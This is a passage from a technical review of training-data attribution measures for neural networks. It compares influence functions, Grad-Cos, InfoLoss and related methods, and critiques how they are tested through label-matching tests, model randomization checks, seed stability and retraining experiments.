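Hanawa and colleagues repaired the three measures by keeping their vectors and replacing the dot product with negative squared distance or cosine similarity. The cosine version of influence functions is called relative influence, and the cosine version of Grad-Dot is called Grad-Cos. The table shows success rates averaged over 12 classifiers for the first two rows and 13 for Grad-Dot.

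| Measure | Class test: dot product | Distance | Cosine | Subclass test: dot product | Distance | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influence function | 0.37 | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.31 | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| Fisher kernel | 0.23 | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.18 | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| Grad-Dot | 0.70 | 0.98 | 0.996 | 0.40 | 0.69 | 0.75 |

Both repairs help every measure in both tests, which is strong evidence that length caused most of the failures. Cosine does better than distance on average in all six comparisons. The reason may lie in how distance treats length:

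$$-\|\phi_{\text{test}} - \phi_i\|^2 = 2\langle \phi_{\text{test}}, \phi_i\rangle - \|\phi_i\|^2 - \|\phi_{\text{test}}\|^2.$$

The middle term penalizes long training vectors. If the network is very confident about the test input, $\phi_{\text{test}}$ is close to zero and the ranking depends almost entirely on this term. The training example with the shortest vector then ranks first, whatever its direction. The top-10 class test gives some support to this account. On the two most accurate networks, those for MNIST and Segment, gradient distance scored 0.57 and 0.43, while Grad-Cos scored 0.95 and 0.84.

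Barshan and colleagues arrived at cosine similarity from a different starting point. They asked which training example could change the test loss most if a program changed its weight while keeping the general effect on the model below a fixed limit. With $\phi_i = I^{-1/2} g_i$, changing the weight by $\varepsilon$ changes the test loss by about $\varepsilon \langle \phi_{\text{test}}, \phi_i \rangle$ in size, while the expected squared change in loss across the data is $\varepsilon^2 \|\phi_i\|^2$. If the limit on the squared change is $\delta^2$, the largest permitted $\varepsilon$ is $\delta / \|\phi_i\|$. The test loss can therefore change by at most

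$$\delta\, \frac{|\langle \phi_{\text{test}}, \phi_i \rangle|}{\|\phi_i\|}.$$

Dividing by the constant $\|\phi_{\text{test}}\|$ turns this into a cosine. A second version limits how far the parameters may move, which changes the denominator to $\|H^{-1} g_i\|$.

Relative influence stayed near chance on CIFAR-10 despite its normalization. The problem may be in how it was calculated rather than in the formula. For logistic regression, the Hessian of the cross-entropy loss and the Fisher information matrix are the same, so measures based on them should produce identical rankings. But on the CIFAR-10 logistic regression, the normalized versions had class-test rates of 0.13 with the Hessian and 0.99 with the Fisher matrix. On TREC, the unnormalized versions scored 0.86 with the Hessian and 0.24 with the Fisher matrix. Hanawa and colleagues do not discuss these gaps. The gaps might come from how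 the program approximated or inverted the matrices, or from a common shortcut that estimates the Fisher matrix from the training labels instead of the model's predicted probabilities.

### The label inside the gradient

Length does not explain why Grad-Cos beat cosine similarity between embeddings in the class test, since both measures normalize their vectors. The explanation is that the loss gradient contains the label. This is easiest to show for softmax regression, a classifier with no hidden layers whose score for class $c$ is $s_c = w_c^\top x$. The gradient with respect to the weights $w_c$ is

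$$\nabla_{w_c} \ell = r_c\, x.$$

The full gradient joins these vectors for all the classes. The dot product for two examples is therefore

$$\langle g, g' \rangle = \sum_c r_c r'_c \langle x, x' \rangle = \langle r, r' \rangle \langle x, x' \rangle.$$

Dividing by the lengths, $\|g\| = \|r\|\,\|x\|$ and $\|g'\| = \|r'\|\,\|x'\|$, gives

$$R_{\text{GC}} = \cos(r, r')\, \cos(x, x').$$

Unlike the second factor, which compares only the inputs, the first compares the residuals and depends heavily on the labels. A residual has a negative entry for the example's own label and positive entries for the other classes. If two examples have the same label, their negative entries are multiplied together, and every term in the dot product is positive. If the labels differ, each negative entry is multiplied by a positive one, so those two terms are negative.

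With three classes, suppose that the test input has the residual (-0.3, 0.2, 0.1). A training example with the same label and the residual (-0.4, 0.3, 0.1) has a residual cosine of

$$\frac{0.12 + 0.06 + 0.01}{\sqrt{0.14}\,\sqrt{0.26}} = 0.996.$$

A training example with the second label and the residual (0.3, -0.4, 0.1) has

$$\frac{-0.09 - 0.08 + 0.01}{\sqrt{0.14}\,\sqrt{0.26}} = -0.84.$$

Even if the second example's input were identical to the test input, Grad-Cos would give it a negative score.

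Hanawa and colleagues point out that the residual cosine is never negative for two examples with the same label and can be negative otherwise. A stronger statement is true. Write a residual as $r = (1 - p_y)(q - e_y)$, where $e_y$ has a 1 in the position of the label and $q$ describes how the network divides the remaining probability among the other classes. The entries of $q$ are non-negative and sum to 1, so its length is at most 1. For two examples with the same label,

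$$\cos(r, r') = \frac{1 + \langle q, q' \rangle}{\sqrt{1 + \|q\|^2}\,\sqrt{1 + \|q'\|^2}} \geq \frac{1}{2},$$

because the numerator is at least 1 and each square root is at most $\sqrt{2}$. For two examples with different labels, the numerator becomes $\langle q, q' \rangle$ minus two non-negative numbers, so it cannot exceed $\|q\|\,\|q'\|$, and the cosine is at most 1/2. Ranking by residual cosine alone therefore puts every training example with the predicted label ahead of all the others, for any number of classes.

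Grad-Cos multiplies the residual cosine by the input cosine, so its highest-scoring example can occasionally have a label other than the predicted one. An example with the predicted label, a residual cosine of 0.6 and an input cosine of 0.5 scores 0.30, while one with another label, a residual cosine of 0.4 and an input cosine of 0.9 scores 0.36.

The same formula shows how a mislabelled example can rank first under Grad-Dot even if its label does not match the prediction. Suppose the network predicts "frog" for a test image but also finds "cat" plausible. The training set contains a well-fitted image of a frog and an image of a cat mislabelled "dog". The table covers the case where both training inputs have the same dot product and the same cosine with the test input.

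| Example | Residual (cat, dog, frog) | Dot product with test residual | Cosine with test residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test input, predicted "frog" | (0.15, 0.02, -0.17) | | |
| Frog labelled "frog" | (0.02, 0.01, -0.03) | 0.008 | 0.97 |
| Cat labelled "dog" | (0.97, -0.99, 0.02) | 0.122 | 0.39 |

Training on the mislabelled cat image makes the network less likely to predict "cat", the main alternative to "frog". The image's Grad-Dot score is therefore about 15 times that of the correctly labelled frog. Like the helpful dog images in Koh and Liang, it may really support the prediction, but hardly anyone would accept it as an explanation.

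**Two classes.** With only two classes, the network can assign the remaining probability to just one other class. The residual is then a positive multiple of (-1, 1) or (1, -1), and the residual cosine is exactly 1 if the labels match and exactly -1 if they don't. Softmax regression gives

$$R_{\text{GC}} = \pm \cos(x, x').$$

Pixel brightness and word counts are never negative, so the cosine between two inputs is not negative either. Grad-Cos therefore gives every training example with the predicted label a score of zero or more, and every other example a score of zero or less. It passes the class test as long as at least one training input with the predicted label shares a nonzero feature with the test input. This can fail when inputs have negative entries. For example, if the test input is (1, 1), a training example (-1, -1) with the opposite label has two cosines of -1, and their product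 is 1, the highest possible score.

A similar identity holds for deep networks with two classes. The loss depends only on the difference $f$ between the two scores, so $g = (p - y) \nabla f$, where $p$ is the probability of class 1 and $y$ is 1 or 0. This gives

$$R_{\text{GC}} = \pm \cos(\nabla f(x), \nabla f(x')).$$

The cosine on the right is the label-free similarity that Charpiat and colleagues proposed. With two classes, using the loss instead of the output in their measure only adds a sign that indicates whether the labels match.

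*Label Leakage and Protection in Two-party Split Learning* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2021), a study of data privacy, derives the same kind of identity for gradients with respect to the activations of an intermediate layer, rather than the parameters. Li, Sun and colleagues observed that the label-free cosine was positive for every pair of examples throughout training, so the full cosine was positive when the two labels matched and negative when they differed. If output gradients with respect to the parameters behave the same way, Grad-Cos almost always passes the class test on a two-class network too.

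### An advantage for measures that use labels

The residual cosine ignores what the inputs look like, yet it scores 100% on the identical class test, as a label lookup does. A perfect score on this test therefore doesn't show that a measure has found similar examples.

A low score on the class test also does not show that a measure is bad at judging similarity. Any measure passes if the program first removes training examples with other labels, so even a comparison of raw pixels would then match Grad-Cos's score.

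The relationship between last-layer cosine and Grad-Cos makes the problem clearer. If a program uses only the gradients of the last layer's weights, the derivation for softmax regression still applies, with the embedding $h$ in place of the input:

$$R_{\text{GC, last layer}} = \cos(r, r')\, \cos(h, h').$$

This version of Grad-Cos is the last-layer cosine multiplied by the residual cosine, a factor that favours matching labels. Hanawa and colleagues used gradients from every layer, so the formula does not fully describe their measure. But on the small CIFAR-10 network, they found that the residual cosine was essential for separating same-class examples from others.

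Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath (2023), in *Don't be fooled*, describe a similar problem with explanations that mark important features of an input. A common test gives a model only the highest-ranked features and measures how well it predicts the true label. They prove that if an explanation method has access to the true label, the model can predict that label better from the selected features than from the whole input, because the method can leave out evidence for other classes. In one of their hypothetical cases, a patient's chance of returning to hospital appears to rise from 55% to 80% because the explanation omits the word "denies" from "denies chest pain".

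Relevance measures can legitimately use labels, because a program that explains a prediction has access to both the predicted label and the training labels. But both tests give a method a higher score for using a label, even though they are meant to measure something else. Jethani and colleagues also prove that a method that uses the predicted label can make the predicted class look more likely than it is. Showing only training examples from that class could have a similar effect on a user.

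A developer who plans to search the whole training set without a filter can use the class test to find out how often users will see a mismatched label. But the test is a poor way to rank measures when only some of them use labels, because a one-line filter would remove the difference.

### Whether the subclass test avoids the problem

Because residual cosine alone does no better than chance in the subclass test, Hanawa and colleagues conjecture that Grad-Cos needs the whole gradient to work well. But the chance result follows from the algebra. With only the merged classes A and B, the residual cosine is 1 for every training example with the predicted label, so it can only identify examples with that label. Labels alone therefore cannot pass the test, though they may still give an advantage.

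Logistic regression provides a direct check because, with two merged classes, Grad-Cos is the cosine of the raw inputs with a plus or minus sign. Any gain over raw-input cosine must therefore come from the sign, apart from complications such as negative input values. The table compares the two measures' success rates in the subclass test.

| Dataset | Raw-input cosine | Grad-Cos |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.96 | 0.98 |
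| CIFAR-10 | 0.31 | 0.39 |
| TREC | 0.81 | 0.87 |
| AGNews | 0.53 | 0.72 |
| Vehicle | 0.66 | 0.83 |
| Segment | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| Average | 0.70 | 0.79 |

The label factor raises the average by about 9 percentage points and the AGNews result by 19. On these classifiers, Grad-Cos uses little information from the model beyond its predicted label. The test uses only correct predictions, so someone who knew the true merged labels could get nearly the same results without a model.

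On neural networks, the label-free factor depends on what the network learned, so Grad-Cos does more than compare inputs and filter them by label. A fair comparison would also filter the embedding measures by label, but Hanawa and colleagues report no such results. This filter cannot lower a measure's success rate in the subclass test, because it removes only training examples from the wrong merged class, which would all have failed. All-layer cosine was slightly ahead of Grad-Cos on the seven networks even without a filter, so Grad-Cos would not lead there if both measures could use the labels. Last-layer cosine was behind Grad-Cos, and the published results do not show how much a filter would help it.

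The subclass test therefore reduces the advantage of measures that use labels but does not remove it. Limiting every measure to candidates with the predicted label would isolate how well each one ranks those candidates, which is the comparison of interest.

### A score that ignores training labels

Normalization keeps the residual's direction and discards its length. Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek (2026), in *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution*, remove the residual altogether. They score a group $S$ of training examples by how much more uncertain the model would be about the test output $f_*$ without them:

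$$\text{InfoLoss}(S) = \text{Ent}[f_* \mid \mathcal{D} \setminus S] - \text{Ent}[f_* \mid \mathcal{D}].$$

Here $\text{Ent}$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. An ordinary trained network gives one fixed output, so it has no uncertainty in this sense. Tailor and colleagues therefore replace it with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that assigns a variance to every output. They build this surrogate from the gradients of the network's outputs and treat classification as regression. For a single training example, the score is

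$$\frac{1}{2}\log\left(1 + \frac{v_{i*}^2}{v_*(\sigma^2 - v_i)}\right).$$

Here $v_*$ and $v_i$ are the variances of the outputs on the test input and the training example, $v_{i*}$ is the covariance of the two outputs, and $\sigma^2$ is the assumed label noise. None of these quantities depends on the training label, so a labelling error no longer raises an example's rank.

Gradient length can still affect the score. When the assumed noise is high, the score is almost proportional to the squared dot product of the two output gradients, so an unusual input with a long output gradient can still rank highest. Tailor and colleagues note that cosine similarity lowers the rank of examples with high variance, whereas their score raises it. Squaring also removes the sign, so the score cannot separate supporting examples from opposing ones.

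They also claim that relative influence is independent of the labels for a model with one output, because the residuals in its numerator and denominator cancel. Only their sizes cancel, because the denominator contains the square root of a squared residual, which is always positive, while the residual in the numerator can be negative. Changing a training label from 1 to 0 therefore reverses the sign of the score, as it does for Grad-Cos.

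To select a group of examples, the method picks them one at a time, accounting for those already chosen. Once it has picked one of twenty near-identical cat photographs, the others resolve less of the remaining uncertainty, so it can pick something different next.

Tailor and colleagues tested the score by adding a small black-and-white pattern to 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images and changing their labels to the next class. The network learned to mislabel any image with the pattern. For each test image with the pattern, 50 of the altered training images counted as correct answers. The table shows the share of these 50 that each measure ranked in its top 50.

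| Measure | Share found |
|---|---|
| InfoLoss | 100% |
| Cosine, last layer | 98.5% |
| Influence function | 5.8% |
| Grad-Dot | 1.0% |
| TRAK | 0.9% |
| Random choice | 1.1% |

The network had learned the pattern almost perfectly, so the altered training images probably had small residuals and short loss gradients, which would explain why Grad-Dot missed them. Last-layer cosine did nearly as well as InfoLoss without using any information theory, so the result is stronger evidence for removing the effect of the residual than for InfoLoss's way of removing it. The task also suits similarity measures, since all the correct images contain the same pattern.

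A score that ignores labels would be at the same disadvantage as embeddings in the identical class test. When Tailor and colleagues retrained models without the chosen examples, they considered only candidates from the test input's own class, to offset the bias towards same-class examples that Hanawa and colleagues had reported for some methods. In effect, they combined a label-free comparison with a class filter, as Grad-Cos does when there are two classes.

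### What normalization loses

Vector length gets in the way when looking for similar examples, but it is needed to estimate influence. If the two-dimensional vectors in the first example are $H^{-1/2} g_i$, removing the training example (3, 9) would raise the test loss by about $3/N$, while removing (0.9, 0.1) would raise it by about $0.9/N$. Cosine similarity ranks (0.9, 0.1) above (3, 9), which is reasonable for judging similarity but wrong for predicting the effect of removal.

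An example that the network fits almost perfectly has a very small gradient. Dividing a gradient by 1,000 makes the example's estimated influence 1,000 times smaller but leaves its cosine unchanged. Grad-Cos could therefore select an example that has almost no effect on the trained model.

Barshan and colleagues measured part of this difference by retraining. For each of 100 random MNIST test digits, they removed the top-ranked training example and retrained a logistic regression. When influence functions chose the example, removing it moved the parameters by an average distance of 0.039, and the root mean squared change in loss across the training set was 0.879. When relative influence chose it, both changes were about ten times smaller. These figures measure the effect on the whole model, not on the test digit, but removing an example that barely moves the parameters is unlikely to change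 any prediction much.

Barshan and colleagues accept that a developer debugging a model may find it useful to see the same high-loss examples repeatedly, since these may be the ones to correct or delete. Normalization would push many of them down the list. It also makes the scores harder to combine. Ordinary influence scores estimate changes in loss, so they can be added up for a group of examples. Cosines are unitless, so their sum does not predict a change in loss.

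## Tests of whether an explanation depends on the trained model

Comparing raw inputs can do well at matching labels without using the network. Hanawa and colleagues therefore add a faithfulness test, which replaces the trained network with a random one and checks whether the ranking of training examples changes. Related checks test whether different test inputs receive different examples, whether a measure can separate two datasets mixed together in training, and whether its ranking stays stable after retraining with a different random seed. *How to Assess the Quality of Attributions?*, a guide in the quanda toolkit's documentation, classes the random-network comparison and the check for repeated examples as heuristics. These two checks test for a property that a good measure should have, without a known right answer to compare against.

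### Replacing the trained network with a random one

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) designed the test for explanations that mark the important parts of an input. They reason that a network's parameters hold what it learned, so an explanation must depend on the parameters to help anyone debug the network. For example, the gradient explanation of the function $f(x) = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$ is the pair $(w_1, w_2)$, which changes whenever the parameters do. They randomized the parameters of whole networks, either all at once or one layer after another, and those of single layers while keeping the others fixed.

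Hanawa and colleagues randomize the whole network and compare rankings of training examples:

1. Train a network and make a second one with the same architecture but random initial parameters.
2. Score all $N$ training examples against a test input under each network.
3. Compute the Spearman rank correlation between the two sets of scores.

If no scores are tied, and $d_i$ is the difference between example $i$'s two ranks, the correlation is

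$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_{i=1}^N d_i^2}{N(N^2-1)}.$$

The correlation is 1 if the two orders are identical, about 0 if they are unrelated, and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. A value near 1 means the measure would rank the training examples in nearly the same order whatever the network had learned. Hanawa and colleagues average the correlation over test inputs and repetitions, as in their other tests, and require the average to be small.

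### Results for inputs, embeddings and gradients

The table shows the average correlations for the seven neural networks.

| Network | Cosine, raw inputs | Cosine, last layer | Cosine, all layers | Dot product, last layer | Grad-Dot | Grad-Cos |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, convolutional | 1.00 | 0.24 | 0.78 | 0.39 | −0.08 | −0.07 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 1.00 | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.04 | −0.02 | 0.01 |
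| CIFAR-10, MobileNetV2 | 1.00 | 0.07 | 0.02 | 0.05 | −0.03 | −0.02 |
| TREC, Bi-LSTM | 1.00 | 0.17 | 0.26 | 0.25 | −0.04 | −0.04 |
| AGNews, Bi-LSTM | 1.00 | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.07 | −0.04 | 0.01 |
| Vehicle, three-layer | 1.00 | −0.09 | −0.01 | 0.85 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Segment, three-layer | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

Raw-input similarity has a correlation of exactly 1 because it doesn't use the model. Grad-Dot, Grad-Cos, influence functions, relative influence and the Fisher kernel all have correlations close to 0 on every network. Correlations for embedding-based similarity vary widely. For example, all-layer cosine has a correlation of 0.78 on MNIST but 0.02 on MobileNetV2.

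Hanawa and colleagues conclude that all-layer cosine fails the test and last-layer cosine passes. They describe last-layer cosine's correlations as low for all datasets and models, which is not true of Segment, where the correlation reached 0.60. They expect values within ±0.088 if the true correlation is zero, and last-layer cosine is also clearly outside that range on MNIST and TREC. In effect, they failed a measure only if its correlation exceeded about 0.7 in at least one case.

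A measure that uses embeddings can depend on the model and still show a high correlation. Multiplying vectors by a random matrix roughly preserves their dot products, so inputs that look alike can have similar embeddings even in an untrained network. If the trained network also keeps similar-looking digits close together, the two rankings will agree, and the measure may accurately reflect both networks. This probably explains the high values on MNIST and Segment, where comparing raw inputs finds the right class most of the time.

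*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) reports a similar problem with the original test, whose results depended on the data distribution. It proposes custom tasks in which the researcher controls what determines the label. In one, each image contains several objects, and one model learns to predict the shape while another learns to predict the digit. Ordinary and guided backpropagation, two saliency methods, passed these modified checks, so the checks gave no reason to prefer either method.

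Researchers could adapt this idea to training examples by training one network to name the animal in a photograph and another to name the furniture, using the same photographs. For a cat on a sofa, a good measure should select training photographs of cats for the first network and of sofas for the second. This would be a harder test than a comparison with a random network, because both networks would have learned something.

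### How labels affect the correlation

The correlation also depends on the number of classes. Consider a measure that always puts the training examples of the predicted class first, but orders the examples within that class, and the remaining examples, independently under each network. Let $p$ be the predicted class's share of the training data, and scale the ranks to run from 0 to 1. The predicted class then has an average rank of $p/2$ and the other examples have an average of $(1+p)/2$, a difference of 1/2. Because the order within each group is independent, only this difference contributes to the covariance between the two rankings:

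$$p(1-p)\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^2 = \frac{p(1-p)}{4}.$$

The variance of evenly spaced ranks from 0 to 1 is 1/12 for a large training set, so

$$\rho = \frac{p(1-p)/4}{1/12} = 3p(1-p).$$

| Balanced classes | Correlation |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.27 |
| 7 | 0.37 |
| 6 | 0.42 |
| 4 | 0.56 |
| 2 | 0.75 |

With a cutoff of 0.7, for example, the same measure would therefore pass with ten classes and fail with two, even though it responds to the network in the same way.

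This calculation assumes that the program keeps the trained network's predicted label when it scores examples under the random network. If it uses the random network's own prediction instead, the two rankings may put different classes first. With balanced classes, the correlation is then $-3p^2$ for test inputs on which the predictions differ. The predictions agree for a share $p$ of the test inputs if these are also balanced, so the average is

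$$p \cdot 3p(1-p) - (1-p) \cdot 3p^2 = 0.$$

A label lookup would then pass with any number of classes.

Hanawa and colleagues' definition doesn't specify which label to use, but their results suggest that they used each network's own prediction. Grad-Cos strongly favours examples with the predicted label. If the label had stayed fixed across networks, the correlation for Grad-Cos on the MNIST logistic regression should have been roughly 0.27 or more, but the published value is −0.03. The values for all six logistic regressions lie between −0.06 and 0.04. Bareeva and colleagues supply only one set of labels in their sample code for quanda, so the toolkit apparently keeps the label fixed. The two versions of the test could give different results for any measure that uses labels.

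Logistic regression with two classes is an extreme case, because Grad-Cos is then the cosine between the raw inputs with a plus or minus sign, whatever the parameters are. Its correlation would be 1 with a fixed label, the same as for raw-input similarity. If each model's own predicted label is used instead, the correlation would be 1 when the predictions agree and −1 when they differ. These values can average out to 0, in which case Grad-Cos would pass the test even though the model affects the ranking only through its predicted label. Hanawa and colleagues used at least four classes, so this problem did not show up in their results.

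### What a low correlation leaves open

Random scores also pass the test. If a program draws new random scores for each network, the two rankings are unrelated and their correlation is about 0, but the top-ranked example explains nothing about the prediction. A low correlation shows only that the ranking changed, so it doesn't establish that the ranking under the trained network reflects what that network learned.

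The correlation also covers the whole training set, although a user sees only the first few examples. Suppose a measure always ranks the same ten of 5,000 training examples first, in the same order, and shuffles the rest for each network. Then $p$ is 0.002, and the formula gives a correlation of about 0.006. The measure would pass the test easily, although every user would see the same ten examples whichever network made the prediction. Comparing the top ten under both networks would reveal the problem.

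Randomizing single layers, as Adebayo and colleagues did, could show which parts of the network affect the ranking. For instance, a gradient measure might respond mainly to the last layer. Hanawa and colleagues' test cannot detect this because it randomizes all layers together.

### Whether different test inputs receive the same examples

An explanation should usually depend on the test input as well as the network. One way to check this is to count the distinct training examples that appear among the top $k$ for at least one test input. Barshan and colleagues used this count to show how a few examples dominate influence functions, and quanda includes it as "top-k cardinality". For 10,000 test inputs, the count can range from $k$, if every input gets the same examples, to $10{,}000k$ or the size of the training set, whichever is smaller.

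The table gives their counts for a logistic regression on MNIST and a convolutional network on CIFAR-10. Relative influence here means the version that limits the expected change in loss.

| Measure | MNIST, top 1 | MNIST, top 5 | CIFAR-10, top 1 | CIFAR-10, top 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influence function | 2,704 | 4,984 | 2,279 | 4,869 |
| Relative influence | 8,776 | 30,431 | 8,336 | 26,550 |

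With influence functions, each top example is shared by about four test inputs on average, while relative influence seldom repeats one. Barshan and colleagues illustrate the cause with a two-class problem in the plane. One outlier was the most influential example for every test input in a large region, and five other high-loss examples were the most influential elsewhere. With relative influence, the outlier's region shrank, and 65 other examples covered the rest of the plane.

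A high count isn't evidence that the examples are relevant. Choosing one example at random for each test input would produce about 9,200 different examples from the standard 60,000 MNIST training images, and about 9,060 from the 50,000 in CIFAR-10. Both figures are higher than those for relative influence. A low count isn't necessarily a fault, since a few unusual examples may affect many predictions. The check is more useful for explanation by similarity, where users can reasonably expect different inputs to have different closest matches.

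Barshan and colleagues also measured how often the top examples were among the test input's nearest neighbours by Euclidean distance. For relative influence, the overlap was 26–35% on MNIST but only 2.6–5.6% on CIFAR-10, depending on the length of the list. For influence functions, it was 1.3–2.7% on MNIST and 0.67–1.24% on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-10, relative influence therefore selected mostly different examples from those a nearest-neighbour search would find. But low overlap does not show that a measure is more faithful, because randomly chosen examples would overlap even less.

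### Mixing a foreign dataset into training

Another check, which Bareeva and colleagues credit to Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), uses a network trained on both CIFAR-10 photographs and handwritten zeros from MNIST. When the test input is a zero, a measure should rank the training zeros above the photographs. A random ranking would put a given zero above a given photograph half the time. Bareeva and colleagues give no scores for particular measures.

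The two datasets are so different that comparing raw pixels would probably be enough to pass the mixed-dataset check. A measure can therefore pass this check even if it completely fails the model randomization test. If all the zeros share one training label, a label lookup would also rank them above every photograph with a different label.

A measure of influence could fail for the opposite reason. Once the network has learned to recognise the zeros, their loss gradients are probably small, so Grad-Dot might rank a badly fitted photograph above them. Like the near-identical cat photographs, the zeros may matter greatly as a group but little individually, so a low rank for each can be correct as an estimate of leave-one-out influence. The check gives clearer evidence of whether a measure finds the group of examples from which the network learned a pattern.

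### Whether rankings survive a change of random seed

Training the same network twice on the same data usually gives different parameters, because the starting values are random and the order of the examples may change. K and Søgaard (2021), in *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples*, tested how much this changes the scores. They trained small convolutional networks to tell 0 from 1 on MNIST and A from B on CoMNIST, a collection of handwritten letters. The training sets had 1,000 examples for MNIST and about 800 for CoMNIST, and accuracy was between 95% and 100%.

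To test the effect of initialization, they changed only the initial parameters across four networks and compared the scores from each pair. The table shows the average Spearman correlation and the overlap between the top tenths of the two rankings, over 200 test inputs. The last two rows are calculated values for balanced classes.

| Measure | Correlation, MNIST | Correlation, CoMNIST | Overlap, MNIST | Overlap, CoMNIST |
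|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out retraining | 0.04 | 0.00 | 19% | 12% |
| Influence function | 0.01 | 0.00 | 26% | 27% |
| TracIn, every step | 0.69 | 0.65 | 55% | 45% |
| TracIn, checkpoints | 0.83 | 0.94 | 56% | 63% |
| Representer points | 0.91 | 0.90 | 62% | 64% |
| Grad-Dot | 0.66 | 0.91 | 59% | 63% |
| Grad-Cos | 0.87 | 0.82 | 55% | 35% |
| Label lookup | 0.75 | 0.75 | 20% | 20% |
| Random scores | 0 | 0 | 10% | 10% |

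K and Søgaard call all these measures extremely sensitive to initialization. This is fair for influence functions and for leave-one-out retraining, which suffers from noise in the retrained outputs, but not for representer points. Still, with two balanced classes, a label lookup has a correlation of $3p(1-p) = 0.75$, so much of the apparent stability of Grad-Cos and representer points may come from ranking the same label first each time. The overlaps are more informative. Even with the best measures, more than a third of the top tenth changes when the initialization changes.

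Changing the order of the training data had less effect on most measures. On MNIST, the correlation was 0.98 for representer points, 0.96 for Grad-Cos and 0.95 for TracIn with checkpoints. It was only 0.43 for the step-by-step version of TracIn, as K and Søgaard expected, because that version assigns each example the change in loss at the training step that used it. Batch size also mattered, with correlations of 0.12 for leave-one-out retraining and 0.01 for influence functions.

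These results weaken the evidence from the model randomization test. Influence scores from two trained networks that solved the same task almost perfectly had a correlation near zero. If that is typical, a correlation near zero with a random network is not evidence about whether the scores reflect what the trained network learned. The two studies used different networks, and K and Søgaard found that small changes in the damping constant changed the influence scores a lot, so their scores may have been unusually noisy. Reporting both correlations for the same measure would settle the question, because a useful measure should agree much better between two trained networks than between a trained and a random one. Raw-input similarity has a correlation of 1 in both comparisons and random scores have a correlation of 0 in both, so neither meets this standard.

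A faithful measure need not agree perfectly across trained networks. One network may recognise cats mainly by their ears and another by their fur, and the measure should then choose different examples for each. A stable measure can also be inaccurate. Representer points were among the most stable measures on CoMNIST, but K and Søgaard found that they failed to pick out examples planted in its training data.

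K and Søgaard propose averaging each score over many networks. They compared averages from two separate sets of 20 networks, which differed in initialization and data order. On MNIST, the overlap between the top-scoring tenths of the training examples rose from 62% with single networks to 89% with averaging for Grad-Cos, and from 68% to 93% for representer points. Averaging did not help influence functions, whose correlation stayed near zero, and the correlation for leave-one-out retraining reached only 0.13. Like datamodels and TRAK, averaged scores are also limited because they describe a training procedure rather than one particular network. Bareeva and colleagues, by contrast, designed quanda for explanations of a single model.

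*f-INE* (2025) builds training randomness into its measure of influence, which it estimates by hypothesis testing. It compares its scores over three training runs with those of LESS, an existing gradient-based method. For each training example, it divides the standard deviation of the scores across runs by the absolute value of their mean. Averaged over the full dataset, this ratio was 64% lower for f-INE than for LESS. However, three runs give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation, and the ratio can change even when the ranking of examples does not. If an example has a mean score of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.05, the ratio is 0.5, but adding 1 to every score lowers it to about 0.05. Adding a constant would not change a rank correlation or the overlap between the top examples.

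## Tests that retrain the model without the chosen examples

Researchers can check claims about influence by deleting training examples, retraining the model and measuring how the prediction changes. The quanda documentation classes such tests as "ground truth" but lists two drawbacks. Retraining takes a lot of computation, and random differences between training runs can hide the effect of a deletion.

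### Deleting one example at a time

Let $f(\theta)$ be the model's output on the test input, such as the log-odds of the predicted label. The leave-one-out test compares the score of each training example $z_i$ with the change

$$\Delta_i = f(\hat\theta) - f(\hat\theta_{-i}),$$

where $\hat\theta_{-i}$ are the parameters after training without $z_i$. The change is positive if the model becomes less confident without the example. The result of the test is the Pearson correlation between the scores and the changes over all training examples, so a measure does well if examples with high scores also cause large drops in confidence.

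The complete test requires one new model for every training example. Deng, Li and colleagues (2024) ran it on 5,000 MNIST digits in *dattri*, a software library for data attribution. They trained 5,000 logistic regressions and 5,000 three-layer neural networks, each without one of the digits. For logistic regression, every measure predicted the effects of removing a digit better than random scores, and TRAK and most versions of influence functions did much better. For the neural network, no measure worked, including TracIn, Grad-Dot and Grad-Cos.

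This failure may occur because the scores estimate influence poorly, or because the measured changes are mostly random, in which case no score could predict them.

### The dispute over influence functions

Koh and Liang reported in 2017 that their influence estimates closely matched the effects of retraining for a logistic regression. The match was looser but still good for their small convolutional network, even though its training had not reached a minimum.

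In *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, Basu, Pope and Feizi (2021) found that influence-function estimates were fairly accurate for shallow networks but often wrong for deeper ones. Accuracy also depended on the network's width, on whether training penalized large weights, and on which test input they examined. A good match between estimates and retraining results on one small network is therefore weak evidence that the estimates are accurate for larger ones.

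In *If Influence Functions Are the Answer, Then What Is the Question?*, Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) questioned whether retraining is the right comparison for influence functions. A deep network retrained from a new starting point can settle on very different parameters, whereas an influence function describes a small change near the existing ones. The paper describes another quantity that influence functions approximate much better. It comes from adjusting the trained network's parameters to raise the loss on the example in question, while penalizing changes in the network's outputs on the training data and large movements of the parameters. The resulting network fits that example less well but otherwise behaves as before.

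This quantity has some appeal for explanation because it concerns the network that made the prediction rather than a new one. But it does not support the usual counterfactual claim about a network trained without the example.

In *A Bayesian Approach to Analysing Training Data Attribution in Deep Learning*, Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023) treated each training example's influence as a random quantity that varies with randomness in the initial parameters and the composition of the batches. The effect of a single training example was often smaller than this variation. They found few pairs of training and test examples with a consistent effect, and recommended using attribution to explain only the predictions on those test examples.

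The *dattri* results suggest that the leave-one-out test was at least partly responsible for the poor results. Influence functions did no better than random scores at predicting the effect of removing a single example from the neural network's training data. But two versions of them did better than random on the same kind of network when the researchers left out half of the training data at a time, so the scores contained some information about influence that the leave-one-out test had failed to detect.

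### Deleting the highest-scoring group

Deleting many examples together produces a larger effect, which is easier to separate from noise. One version of this test counts how many of the highest-scoring examples a researcher must delete before the retrained network's prediction changes. The researcher ranks the training set for one test input, deletes the first $k$ examples, retrains, and repeats with a larger $k$ if the prediction is unchanged.

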